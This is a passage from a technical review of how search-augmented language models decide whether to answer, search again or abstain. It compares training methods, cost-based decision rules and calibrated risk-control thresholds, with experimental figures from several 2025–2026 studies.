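Further searches can also make a system less likely to decline to answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, January 2026) defines over-searching as continuing to search after it has stopped improving the results. The study used 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions are about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rest on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some are ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?").

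Across nine models, access to search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. It also doubled the computation needed per correct response. One small model, Hermes 3 3B, accounts for most of the drop in abstention, falling from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight declined only modestly on average, from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them improved slightly.

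When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit from zero to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven searches, while its abstention rate kept falling. In the *Minecraft* experiments by Thakur and colleagues, models also abstained less often when they could search again.

A likely reason is that a longer search has more chances to turn up something that looks like an answer. The models in Xie and colleagues' study abstained on only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when every retrieved document seemed to support an answer, compared with 89% to 99% when every document indicated that the question had no answer. Some of this difference may come from the questions themselves. Documents indicating that a question has no answer are also rare, because people seldom write that something is unknown. They made up only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable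 questions.

Telling the six tested models that they could abstain raised their average rate of correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, but reduced accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding examples of good abstentions raised correct abstention to 63.4%. Planting ten documents per question that indicated there was no answer raised it only to 53.8%, perhaps because searches often didn't retrieve them.

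A requirement list would limit some of this searching. If asked how many eggs tigers lay, Certify would look at no more than 20 passages and should then abstain. It would probably do worse if asked for the capital of Georgia, because its entity check ignores anything in brackets in a title. Pages called "Georgia (country)" and "Georgia (U.S. state)" would both pass, and Certify would answer Tbilisi or Atlanta, whichever appeared in more passages.

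## Training the model to withhold unsupported answers

The methods described so far leave the generator unchanged and control it from outside, with a judge, a checker or a search procedure. Another approach is to train the generator to decline when the retrieved passages don't support an answer. If this works, the system needs no extra component.

### Why examples with answers are not enough

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. For a RAG generator, each example usually contains a question, passages that support an answer, and the answer. Training makes the model more likely to give that answer when it receives the question and passages.

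Li and colleagues point out that such examples leave the model's behaviour undefined when the support is missing. Suppose one model answers "1969" when given the director and birth passages about *Parasite*, but abstains when given only the award passage. Another answers "1969" in both cases. If every training example includes the supporting passages, the two models have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces), so training doesn't favour the model that abstains.

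Training on answers alone tends to produce a model that always answers. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, and it answered every test question whose supporting passages they had removed, usually giving the reference answer a higher probability than a refusal. When Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on answers alone, its abstention rate fell to zero, from 11.8% on MuSiQue and 9.2% on HotpotQA. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model that declined 65.0% of the questions it should have declined. A version trained without the refusal examples never declined.

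### An early attempt to add refusals

Joren and colleagues also tried adding refusals to the training data. They took 2,000 examples and changed the answer to "I don't know" in 400 of them. In one version they picked the 400 at random, and in another they picked from the examples whose passages their judge had rated insufficient. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

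| Training of Mistral 7B | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 / 59.4 / 11.8 | 46.6 / 44.2 / 9.2 |
| Answers only | 31.4 / 68.6 / 0 | 43.4 / 56.6 / 0 |
| 400 refusals, chosen at random | 23.0 / 75.8 / 1.2 | 41.6 / 57.6 / 0.8 |
| 400 refusals, all with insufficient passages | 23.0 / 74.8 / 2.2 | 41.2 / 56.8 / 2.0 |

Both trained models abstained less than the untrained model and gave more wrong answers. The training data may explain why. Joren and colleagues drew the 2,000 examples from HotpotQA questions, and the judge rated the passages sufficient for only 44% of those questions, so about 1,120 examples would have had insufficient passages. Changing 400 of those to refusals left about 720, nearly two-thirds, in which the model was still trained to give the reference answer. Joren and colleagues also kept whichever version of each trained model gave the most correct answers,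 which favours versions that rarely abstain.

### Three contexts for each question

In September 2026, Li and colleagues published Regime Boundary Alignment, a method that avoids these mixed signals. Each training question comes with three contexts, which could look like this for the *Parasite* question:

| Context | Passages | Target response |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Director and birth | 1969 |
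| Support plus distractor | Director, birth and award | 1969 |
| Distractor alone | Award | Insufficient information. |

The question and the reference answer are the same in all three, so the model can't learn to refuse certain kinds of question. It has to base the decision on the passages. The loss for one question has a term for each context:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(g; q, C^{+}) + \alpha\,\ell(g; q, C^{\pm}) + \gamma\,\ell(a_0; q, C^{0})$$

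Here $q$ is the question, $g$ the reference answer and $a_0$ the fixed refusal. The contexts $C^{+}$, $C^{\pm}$ and $C^{0}$ are the three rows of the table, in order. Each $\ell$ is the negative log-probability the model assigns to the whole target response. The term for $C^{\pm}$ teaches the model to keep answering when a distractor contradicts the support. The term for $C^{0}$ supplies the refusal target that ordinary fine-tuning lacks. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\gamma$ to 0.5. Their main comparison sets $\gamma$ to 0, which trains the model on answers alone.

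A low loss guarantees that the model assigns the right response, whether answering or refusing, a higher probability than the wrong one. If the wrong response is at least as probable as the right one, the right one has a probability of at most one half, so its $\ell$ is at least $\log 2$. With the weights above, a loss below about 0.35 therefore means that the right response is more probable in all three contexts. The guarantee covers only the contexts used to compute the loss, not other kinds of insufficient evidence.

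Li and colleagues trained models on 2,147 sets of three contexts and tested on 863 other questions from four datasets, asking each question with and without supporting evidence. The percentages below are averages over the datasets, and those for trained models are medians of three runs.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Correct with support | Answered without support |
|---|---|---|
| None, but instructed to abstain | 30.06 | 33.15 |
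| Answers only | 66.13 | 100 |
| Refusals only | 0 | 0 |
| Answers, plus refusals with unrelated contexts | 65.62 | 66.58 |
| Regime Boundary Alignment | 66.13 | 0 |

The full method eliminated unsupported answers without a measurable loss of accuracy. The two figures of 66.13% match partly by coincidence. In a question-by-question comparison, accuracy changed by −0.58 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.84 to 0.67. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gave almost the same results.

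The row with unrelated contexts shows why the distractors have to match the question. In that version, the refusal examples used documents from other questions, and the model still answered 66.58% of the unsupported cases. It had apparently learned to refuse when the passages were off topic, which many models already do fairly well. On TriviaQA, whose single-fact questions a model can often answer from memory, it answered 99.22% of the unsupported cases.

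The training contexts came from BM25 searches. When Li and colleagues tested the model on a dense retriever's failures instead, it answered only 0.10% of them, which suggests that it had not just learned to recognise something peculiar to BM25's failures.

### One supporting passage is enough to bring back the guessing

Li and colleagues then tested the model on partial evidence, with contexts that keep one supporting passage but lack the rest of the chain. The model answered 83.07% of these cases, compared with 100% for the model trained only on answers. It also answered 76.50% to 99.30% of cases in three other sets of contexts constructed to be insufficient, including one based on negation.

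The model has therefore learned to detect when a search has found nothing useful, but not whether the evidence is complete. It would probably abstain if given only the award passage and answer if given only the director passage, although neither gives the birth year.

In the training data, every context with a refusal target lacked all the supporting passages, and every context with an answer target had the complete set. A model could therefore fit every example by answering whenever it sees any supporting passage. This is a narrower form of the problem with answer-only training, because contexts with one missing hop have no target. Adding such contexts to the training data is an obvious next step, though the model might then learn to recognize them by traces of how they were built. Li and colleagues leave the problem open.

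### Rewarding the verdict on the evidence

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) uses a different method that directly scores the model's verdict on its evidence. It trains the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

In GRACE, the model either quotes the sentences that support its answer and then gives the answer, or reports that the evidence is insufficient and tries to answer from its own knowledge. An abstention is therefore a warning that can come with an answer, and a system that must not show unsupported answers would have to remove the answer.

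To build the training data, Zhao and colleagues collected passages for each question in five ways: BM25, a dense retriever, a dense retriever with results reranked by a second model, random selection, and direct use of the passages marked as supporting. They made about half of the evidence sets sufficient by replacing the lowest-ranked passages with any missing support. In the other half, they replaced all the supporting passages with distractors. They kept the number of passages the same so that the model could not use it to tell whether the evidence was sufficient.

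| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | 0 |
| Valid format, wrong verdict on the evidence | 0.5 |
| Correctly reports that the evidence is insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correctly treats the evidence as sufficient | 1.5, plus credit for the quoted evidence and the answer |

Suppose the model is given only the award passage but learned Bong Joon-ho's birth year during training. It earns 0.5 if it presents "1969" as supported by the passage, even though the answer is true, and 1.5 if it reports that the evidence is insufficient, whether or not it adds "1969".

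The next table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA and on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. It gives the percentage of correct answers when the search had returned the marked evidence, the percentage of correct warnings when it had not, and the average of the two. ARENA is an earlier reinforcement learning method whose rewards do not account for missing evidence.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | QASPER | HotpotQA |
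|---|---|---|
| None, with three examples in the prompt | 78.83 / 42.23 / 60.53 | 89.53 / 60.78 / 75.16 |
| Fine-tuning on GRACE's data | 62.25 / 67.33 / 64.79 | 84.12 / 44.12 / 64.12 |
| ARENA | 73.50 / 20.72 / 47.11 | 90.54 / 38.73 / 64.64 |
| GRACE | 74.25 / 74.90 / 74.58 | 91.55 / 66.18 / 78.87 |

On QASPER, GRACE clearly improved the model's judgement of the evidence. On HotpotQA, the trained model gave correct warnings on 11 more of the 204 questions than the untrained model, in a single training run. GRACE also worked less well with Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 66.73% on HotpotQA, slightly below the 69.00% from ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

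HotpotQA questions usually need two passages, and Zhao and colleagues count evidence as sufficient only if the search returned all the marked passages, so many of the 204 insufficient cases probably contained one of the two. GRACE's model gave a warning in two-thirds of these cases, while the model from Li and colleagues abstained on only 17% of its partial-evidence cases. The tests differ, though, and most of GRACE's warning ability didn't come from the training, since the untrained Qwen3-4B already gave a warning in 61% of the same cases.

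### Do outcome rewards distort the judgement?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that rewarding only the final answer distorts a model's judgement of whether the evidence is sufficient. If a model is rewarded for guessing "1969" from inadequate passages, the reward reinforces both the guess and the mistaken judgement that the passages were sufficient. They base this conclusion on a comparison between GRACE and search agents that they describe as trained on sparse outcome rewards. On HotpotQA, these agents judged sufficiency correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 83.7% for GRACE.

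This comparison is weak evidence. The agents normally search several times, but Zhao and colleagues gave them a single turn and counted a request for another search as an abstention. In the main HotpotQA test, the agent R1-Searcher recognised insufficient evidence almost as often as GRACE did (65.20% against 66.18%), so its lower score must come mostly from asking to search again when it already had enough evidence. On QASPER, the agents judged whether the evidence was sufficient about as well as GRACE did.

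ARENA provides a better comparison because Zhao and colleagues applied it to the same Qwen3-4B. After ARENA training, correct warnings fell from 60.78% to 38.73% on HotpotQA and from 42.23% to 20.72% on QASPER. ARENA used different training data, so the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The drops are consistent with the other results for training that never rewards a refusal.

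### The model's own knowledge or the evidence

Chen and colleagues, who favour a separate judge, see a deeper fault in training a model to abstain. They argue that rewarding the outcome of an answer teaches the model which questions it can answer, regardless of the passages it is given.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a correct answer a reward of 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected reward of $2p-1$, which is better than abstaining only when $p$ is above one half. When the researchers gave abstentions −1 as well, a guess never scored worse than an abstention, and Llama 3.1 8B almost stopped abstaining. Compared with that reward, the three-valued one lowered the share of wrong answers from 47.7% to 18.8% across four datasets with retrieval, but it also lowered the share of correct answers from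 52.2% to 44.4%.

*Divide-Then-Align* explicitly accounts for the model's memory. Sun and colleagues sort questions by whether the model can usually answer them without passages and whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. They then train the model to prefer a refusal only when neither its memory nor the passages supply the answer.

Suppose again that the passages don't give Bong's birth year. The four methods encourage these responses.

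| Method | Model remembers the year | Model doesn't remember it |
|---|---|---|
| Regime Boundary Alignment | Abstain | Abstain |
| GRACE | Report insufficient evidence | Report insufficient evidence |
| TruthRL | Answer "1969" | Abstain |
| Divide-Then-Align | Answer "1969" | Abstain |

The criticism fits TruthRL and Divide-Then-Align, and Wei and colleagues attribute TruthRL's gains to a model that better recognises the limits of its knowledge. This is a fault only if the operator wants every answer to rest on the passages. TruthRL's Llama model does use the passages, since on the CRAG benchmark it abstained on 45.0% of questions without retrieval and 24.0% with it. But the reward for a correct answer is the same whether the model found it in the passages or recalled it from memory.

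The criticism doesn't fit the other two methods, whose training signal depends on whether the passages support the answer. Chen and colleagues include GRACE in their general argument, though they acknowledge elsewhere that its reward has an explicit term for sufficiency. They also cite the near-chance results of answer-based signals on NeoQA, but those signals came from a generator not trained to abstain, so the results are weak evidence about generators with that training.

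Training a model with a signal based on the evidence doesn't guarantee that it will judge the evidence well. Li and colleagues' model was trained this way and still answered most of the questions for which it had only partial evidence.

Li and colleagues also tested their own version of Divide-Then-Align, which answered every unsupported question and got only 33.74% of the supported ones right. This is hard to reconcile with the original results, in which three trained models declined 57% to 68% of the questions that neither source could answer. The adaptation may have caused the discrepancy, so the comparison is a poor guide to which method is better.

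### Does the habit survive further training?

Operators and vendors often train a model further, for example to improve its reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that this can weaken a trained habit of abstaining, citing two 2025 studies. According to their summary, Song and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for reasoning reduced refusals on unanswerable questions, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that fine-tuning for reasoning lowered abstention across 20 datasets.

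Both ARENA and Mistral 7B abstained less after training that rewarded only answers. Neither result directly tests a model trained with GRACE or Regime Boundary Alignment, and the papers on those two methods don't report what happens to their models after further training. There is little reason to expect such a model to keep abstaining, however, if later examples always contain an answer, because they again give it no target for unsupported contexts. An operator could mix some refusal examples into the later training, but would need to repeat the abstention tests afterwards either way.

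Zhao and colleagues checked whether GRACE training lowered Qwen3-4B's score on a set of general knowledge questions. It scored 66.0% before training and 66.1% or 67.6% after, depending on the training dataset.

### Cost compared with a separate gate

The main practical argument for training is that nothing extra has to run. A model trained with Regime Boundary Alignment generates its response in the ordinary way, without a verifier or a threshold. Chen and colleagues object that every refused question still requires a call to the generator. This is true, but a two-word refusal takes little time to generate, so most of the time goes to processing the passages. The objection is stronger against GRACE, whose model reasons about the evidence before it answers.

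Training also ties the ability to one model. Chen and colleagues note that an operator would have to repeat the training after every model update, and that customers of a closed model can often supply training data but not a new training objective. Customers with that restriction cannot use rewards such as those of GRACE and TruthRL. They could more easily use Regime Boundary Alignment, because its targets are ordinary text. They could upload the three versions of each question as normal fine-tuning examples and lose only the exact weighting of the terms in the objective.

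A separate gate also has drawbacks. When Chen and colleagues used RINSE as the gate, the 12 generators they tested still answered about half of the insufficient cases, and they answered only 78.3% of the sufficient cases, down from 86.1%. The gate cut generation time by 13.3%. The 0% that Regime Boundary Alignment achieved on complete retrieval misses is far better, but those misses are easier to recognise than many of the cases RINSE had to judge.

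For questions with one missing fact, a strong separate judge has worked better so far. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge, Search-R1 answered fewer than one in ten of the unanswerable twins in the Certify tests. That is far below the 83.07% in the partial-evidence test, though the tests used different questions and searches.

A judge could also help train the generator. GRACE needs annotators to mark the supporting sentences for every training question, which Zhao and colleagues name as one of its main limitations. Chen and colleagues suggest that a separate judge could supply the sufficiency signal for such rewards. The generator would also learn the judge's mistakes, so if the judge accepted incomplete chains, the generator would learn to answer from them.

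## Setting the rule for answering, searching again or declining

The assessment of the evidence will sometimes be wrong, whether a separate judge or the generator makes it. The operator therefore has to choose how much confidence to require before the system answers. That choice depends mainly on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one.

### The cost of a wrong answer

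The basic rule comes from pattern recognition. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the best policy for a system that can refuse to classify an input. The system should refuse when the expected loss from classifying is greater than the loss from refusing (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023, *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*).

To apply this to questions, let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost $c$, and an abstention be worth 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it is worth on average

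$$p - c(1-p)$$

Answering has positive expected value when $p > c/(1+c)$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct and $c$ is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. If the harm equals the benefit, $c$ is 1 and the system should answer when $p$ is above 0.5. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 0.9.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose stating the same rule in a test's instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because it loses $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, or 9 points when $t = 0.9$.

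Training can also build a threshold into a model. TruthRL's reward of −1 for a wrong answer corresponds to $c = 1$, whatever the user prefers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) criticises rewards of this kind for fixing one attitude to risk, and proposes training models to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. Wu and colleagues tried this earlier, but their training didn't produce distinct behaviour for different targets.

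The rule works only if $p$ is accurate, and a model's own confidence usually isn't. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open models on question answering and three other kinds of task. The models' average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the dataset.

An operator with labelled questions can count the right and wrong answers given at each threshold instead of trusting the stated confidence. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) reports such figures for CoRM-RAG, a system that scores its evidence and abstains on the lowest-scoring questions. The test used a deliberately biased version of Natural Questions.

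| Questions answered out of 100 | Accuracy | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.6% | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| 80 | 62.0% | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| 50 | 78.0% | 39.0 | 11.0 |

Declining the first 20 questions loses 3 right answers and avoids 17 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile if $c$ is above 0.18. Declining the next 30 loses 10.6 right answers and avoids 19.4 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile if $c$ is above 0.55. Even an operator who considers a wrong answer only as bad as a right answer is good ($c = 1$) should therefore decline at least half of these questions.

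### Paying for another search

Another search can turn an abstention into an answer, but it takes time and money. Let $V$ be the value of the best choice available now, which is $p - c(1-p)$ if the system would answer and 0 if it would abstain. Suppose that a search costs $k$ and has probability $r$ of finding evidence that raises this value to $V'$, and otherwise changes nothing. Searching is worthwhile when

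$$r(V' - V) > k$$

Suppose a system holds the director and award passages about *Parasite* and would abstain. To use invented numbers, a query for Bong Joon-ho's date of birth has an 80% chance of finding the missing passage, which would make the answer 95% likely to be right. If $c$ is 9, $V'$ is 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the search is worth up to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of a right answer. If the new passage could raise the chance of being right only to 85%, the system would still abstain and the search would be worthless.

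A failed query suggests that the collection may not contain the fact, so the system should lower $r$ after each failure. A lower $r$ can justify stopping before the system exhausts a fixed budget.

The formula accounts for only the next search, which is a weakness for multi-hop questions. A first query that finds only the director's name doesn't make the *Parasite* question answerable, but it makes the second query possible. A system that continued only when the next search was worthwhile on its own would stop too early.

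### True answers without support

So far, the rule treats all right answers alike. An operator may value a right answer less if the passages don't support it, because nobody can check it against them. Let $s$ be the probability that the answer is right and supported, and $m$ the probability that it is right but unsupported. If a right but unsupported answer is worth $w$, the system should answer when

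$$s + wm > c(1 - s - m)$$

Setting $w$ to 1 gives a correctness policy, which depends only on whether the answer is right. Setting it to $-c$ penalizes a true but unsupported answer as much as a false one. The condition then simplifies to $s > c/(1+c)$, which is a strict gate.

Suppose the evidence set contains only the passage with Bong's birth year, and the generator has a 97% chance of correctly naming the director of *Parasite* from memory. Then $s$ is 0 and $m$ is 0.97. With $c = 9$, the system should answer if $w$ is above about 0.28. The system therefore answers under the correctness policy and declines under the strict gate, although both penalize a false answer equally.

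A correctness policy can also block an answer that a sufficiency policy would allow. If the only passage about Bong's birth wrongly gives 1972, the evidence still counts as sufficient. But a correctness policy might block the answer if the generator learned the right year in training and is therefore less confident in 1972.

The ICLR 2026 paper *Evidence-Gated Scientific QA with Explicit Abstention and Page-Level Provenance* describes Pororoca, a system with a strict gate for high-risk scientific questions. Pororoca compares the evidence with a fixed threshold and abstains if the evidence falls short, even if the model could answer correctly without it. The decision is deterministic, so an auditor can later reconstruct why the system answered or declined.

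### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Joren and colleagues call it "heavy-handed" to abstain whenever the evidence is insufficient, because models answer some of those questions correctly. They instead decide when to abstain by combining a sufficiency label with the generator's confidence in its answer.

The label came from FLAMe, the smaller of their two judges. To measure an open model's confidence, they sampled 20 answers to each question and repeatedly asked the model whether those answers were right. This would have cost too much with commercial models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. A logistic regression then used the label and the confidence to predict whether the answer would be wrong, and the system abstained if the predicted risk was too high.

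Because the label is either yes or no, this amounts to two confidence thresholds. A generator with sufficient evidence can answer at lower confidence than one without it. The operator can move both thresholds together to answer more or fewer questions.

The combination raised the accuracy of Gemini, GPT and Gemma on the questions they answered by 2–10%, compared with using confidence alone. The largest gain, more than 10%, was for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions with the best scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5% on the same dataset when it answered about 70% of the questions.

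The label added nothing for Gemma on MuSiQue, where the regression gave it a weight of zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of these questions correctly overall, and Joren and colleagues think its confidence alone predicted most of the errors. Gemma also failed on more than three-quarters of the MuSiQue questions with sufficient evidence, so a "sufficient" label was a poor sign that the answer would be right.

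This method follows a correctness policy, because it allows a confident answer without supporting evidence. An operator who wants a strict rule could require both sufficient evidence and high confidence. The confidence requirement would then only catch cases where the generator misreads good evidence.

### When a gate pays for itself

Chen and colleagues' results with RINSE as a gate show how to apply the cost rule. For every 100 cases, the gate blocked 12.5 answers when the evidence was insufficient (the answer rate fell from 63.6% to 51.1%) and 7.8 when it was sufficient (from 86.1% to 78.3%).

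Count each answer from sufficient evidence as worth 1 and each answer from insufficient evidence as costing $c$. If a share $f$ of the questions lack evidence, the gate pays when $12.5fc > 7.8(1-f)$, or

$$c > 0.62 \times \frac{1-f}{f}$$

If half the questions lack evidence, $c$ has to be above about 0.62. If only a fifth do, $c$ has to be above about 2.5, because the gate then blocks fewer bad answers and more good ones.

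But if $c$ is too high, the operator would do better to switch the system off. When half the questions lack evidence, the gated generators give 51.1 unsupported answers for every 78.3 supported ones, so their answers do more harm than good once $c$ is above 1.53. When a fifth lack evidence, the limit is 6.1. At this threshold, the gate is worth having only if $c$ is between 0.62 and 1.53 when half the questions lack evidence, or between 2.5 and 6.1 when a fifth do.

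The range is narrow because the gate removes only a fifth of the unsupported answers. When half the questions lack evidence, 42.5% of answers are unsupported without the gate and 39.5% with it.

The calculation slightly understates the gate's benefit because it treats every answer from sufficient evidence as right. Some of the blocked answers must have been misreadings of that evidence, so the gate should become worthwhile at a slightly lower $c$. The figures are also averages over 12 generators at one threshold. RINSE produces a score, so an operator with a high $c$ can choose a stricter threshold.

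A stricter judge suits a higher $c$. The judge that Li, Zou and colleagues built for S2G-RAG accepted only 6.44% of insufficient evidence sets but rejected 31.60% of sufficient ones. If a generator answered every question this judge accepted, and half the questions lacked evidence, the system would do better than always declining until $c$ reached about 10.6. The two judges were evaluated on different tests, so this doesn't show that one is better, but it does show how much the balance between the two kinds of error matters.

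### Thresholds with a guarantee

An operator can choose a threshold by trying several on labelled questions not used to train the system, as Qiu and colleagues did for SURE-RAG. But the risk measured on a few hundred questions is only an estimate, so the most permissive threshold that appears safe may look safe partly by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate statistical problem from the quality of the confidence scores.

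Conformal risk control deals with this problem by adding a safety margin. The operator chooses a target risk $\alpha$ and an acceptable probability $\delta$ that the method will fail to meet it. The simplest of the versions that Kotte compares works like this:

1. Run the system on a set of labelled questions, called calibration data, and record each answer's score and whether it was bad.
2. Start with the strictest threshold. Count the $n$ answers that pass and calculate the share $\hat{R}$ that are bad.
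3. Approve the threshold if $\hat{R} + \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)} \le \alpha$.
4. Loosen the threshold and repeat until one fails, then use the last one that passed.

With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both set to 10%, a threshold that lets through 500 answers passes only if at most 4.5% of them are bad. A threshold that lets through fewer than 150 can't pass even if all of them are good. More precise tests need less data. For example, a single threshold with 5 bad answers out of 100 would pass an exact binomial test.

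The guarantee is that the true risk among answered questions will exceed $\alpha$ with probability at most $\delta$. It assumes the calibration questions and future questions are drawn independently from the same distribution. It covers only the average over all answered questions, so a system with a guaranteed risk of 10% might be wrong on 5% of the single-fact questions it answers and 30% of the multi-hop ones.

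Some methods instead guarantee that the risk will meet the target on average over possible calibration samples. A 10% target would be met if half the samples gave a risk of 5% and the other half 15%, so an operator who calibrates only once could exceed it. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) therefore reports both the average risk and how stable the rule is across 100 random splits of the data.

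No method can reach a low target without abstaining often if the underlying system is bad. Suppose it is wrong on a share $\mu$ of questions. In the best case, every abstention removes a wrong answer, and the system still has to abstain on at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of the questions. The models in Kotte's tests were wrong on 44.1% of TriviaQA questions on average, so a target of 10% would require them to decline at least 37.9%. On Natural Questions, where they were wrong 80.4% of the time, the minimum is 78.2%. The real figures are higher, because no score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. An operator can calculate this minimum before building anything.

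*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of guarantee to a system that can answer without retrieval. The system answers from memory if its uncertainty is below one threshold. Otherwise it retrieves passages and answers if its uncertainty is then below a second threshold. If not, it abstains. BalanceRAG tests the thresholds in pairs, because setting each one separately tends to be too cautious. From the pairs that pass, it chooses the one that lets the system answer the most questions.

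On TriviaQA with a 15% target, Qwen2.5-7B answered almost every question, 64.1% of them from memory, and 11.6% of its answers were wrong. When the method also capped retrieval at 20%, the model answered 82.6% of the questions from memory and 17.3% after retrieval, and its error rate rose to 13.0%. The method's advantage over always retrieving depends on what the model already knows. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.2 3B gave more correct answers at the same target when it always retrieved (489 compared with 447).

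The cap seems to limit how many answers use retrieval, so the number of searches can exceed it. With the same 20% cap on TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B answered 53.2% of the questions from memory and 12.8% after retrieval, and abstained on the rest. The procedure requires retrieval before abstention, so the model would have run searches for 46.8% of the questions. Jia and colleagues also don't count the computation used to estimate uncertainty, so their figures overstate the total saving.

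The guarantee covers correctness, judged mainly by whether an answer was similar enough to the reference. Most of Qwen's approved answers had no passages to support them. To guarantee support, an operator would have to label every unsupported answer in the calibration data as bad, even if it is true.

### When the questions change

A guarantee based on last month's questions may not hold this month if more of the questions lack sufficient evidence. Suppose a gate lets through 80% of questions with sufficient evidence and 10% of those without, and the generator answers everything it receives. If a fifth of the questions lack evidence, 3% of the answers are unsupported. The gate's error rates don't change, but the share of unsupported answers rises to 11% if half the questions lack evidence and 33% if four-fifths do. Questions without evidence could easily become more common after a product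 launch, when users ask about features that the documents don't yet describe.

Kotte tested a more drastic change by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another. The risk exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. The models were wrong on at least 40% of the questions in each new dataset, so even a perfect method would have had to decline a third or more of them to meet the target.

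Updating the threshold as errors come in works for slower changes. When the data were ordered to simulate gradual drift, updating reduced the number of settings that missed the target from 15 of 25 to 1. But updating also failed in 14 of the 16 abrupt cases.

A system normally gets feedback only on the questions it answers. Kotte proves that, with this feedback alone, no method that ever answers can guarantee the target under arbitrary changes. A monitor that also received feedback on whether the withheld answers would have been right met the target in all 16 cases by abstaining whenever it was uncertain. Operators rarely have such complete feedback, but they could have people check a random sample of the declined questions, which would at least reveal a change early.

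The evidence can change even if the questions don't. Yi Chen, Daiwei Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that a similar guarantee failed when they added distracting material that the calibration data had lacked. Changing the retriever or importing new documents is therefore also a reason to recalibrate.

### What to return instead of an answer

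An abstention can be worth more or less than 0. If it is worth $a$, the system should answer when $p > (c+a)/(1+c)$, so it should decline more often when declining is more useful. With $c = 9$, the threshold is 0.9 when $a$ is 0. If the system can pass the question to an expert, and the expert's answer is worth 0.6 after subtracting the cost of their time, the threshold rises to 0.96. If declining leaves someone without help and is worth −0.5, the threshold falls to 0.85.

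A system such as Certify can name the missing fact with little extra work because it already has a list of required facts. If it reports that the passages identify *Parasite*'s director but not his year of birth, the user knows what to look up or which document to add. But the report is only as reliable as the list, and a wrongly named gap could send the user looking for something the system already has.

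A system can also give a partial answer. Yi Chen and colleagues study a method that splits a draft into claims, scores each one and removes those below a calibrated threshold. The method guarantees that all the remaining claims will be true with a chosen probability, such as 90%. At strict targets, it often left little or nothing of the draft, even though the experiments supplied reference material meant to be sufficient for the question. The usual measure also counts an empty response as fully factual.

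They therefore also measure whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question. If the filter reduces a draft about *Parasite* to "Bong Joon-ho directed the film", the result is true but doesn't give his year of birth. The filter can only remove claims, so it can't add an answer that the draft lacked.

A third option is to give the answer with a warning that the passages don't support it, as GRACE can. A warning should reduce the harm of a wrong answer if it makes people check before acting, but checking also makes a right answer less valuable. Suppose an answer with a warning scores 0.5 if right and −1 if wrong, while an answer without one scores 1 if right and −9 if wrong. The system should then abstain when $p$ is below 0.67, answer with a warning when it is between 0.67 and 0.94, and answer without one above that. If readers ignore the warning, a wrong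 answer does as much harm as it would without one, so the operator should measure how readers respond before relying on these thresholds.

### Tracing a refusal to its source

A system with several checks can refuse to answer at any of them, and the final message may look the same each time. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell these refusals apart. The system in the paper retrieves up to eight passages about a claim, and a judge model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, decides whether they support or refute the claim. A program then checks the judge's reply against validation rules and, if the verdict fails, changes it to "not enough information".

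The researchers tested 293 claims using small collections that contained the annotated evidence. The system returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence should have settled, although the judge had received all the annotated evidence for 33 of them. Verdicts saved before validation showed that the judge itself had abstained on 15 of those 33 claims and that the validation rules had overturned its verdict on the other 18.

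One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The judge found the right passage and reasoned that it refuted the claim, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. The program found no passage to back that verdict, so it replaced the verdict. A better retriever or more searching would not have helped.

The rules changed 24 verdicts in all. The table shows how many of these matched the reference verdict, and the last column shows the result of applying the cost rule to those counts.

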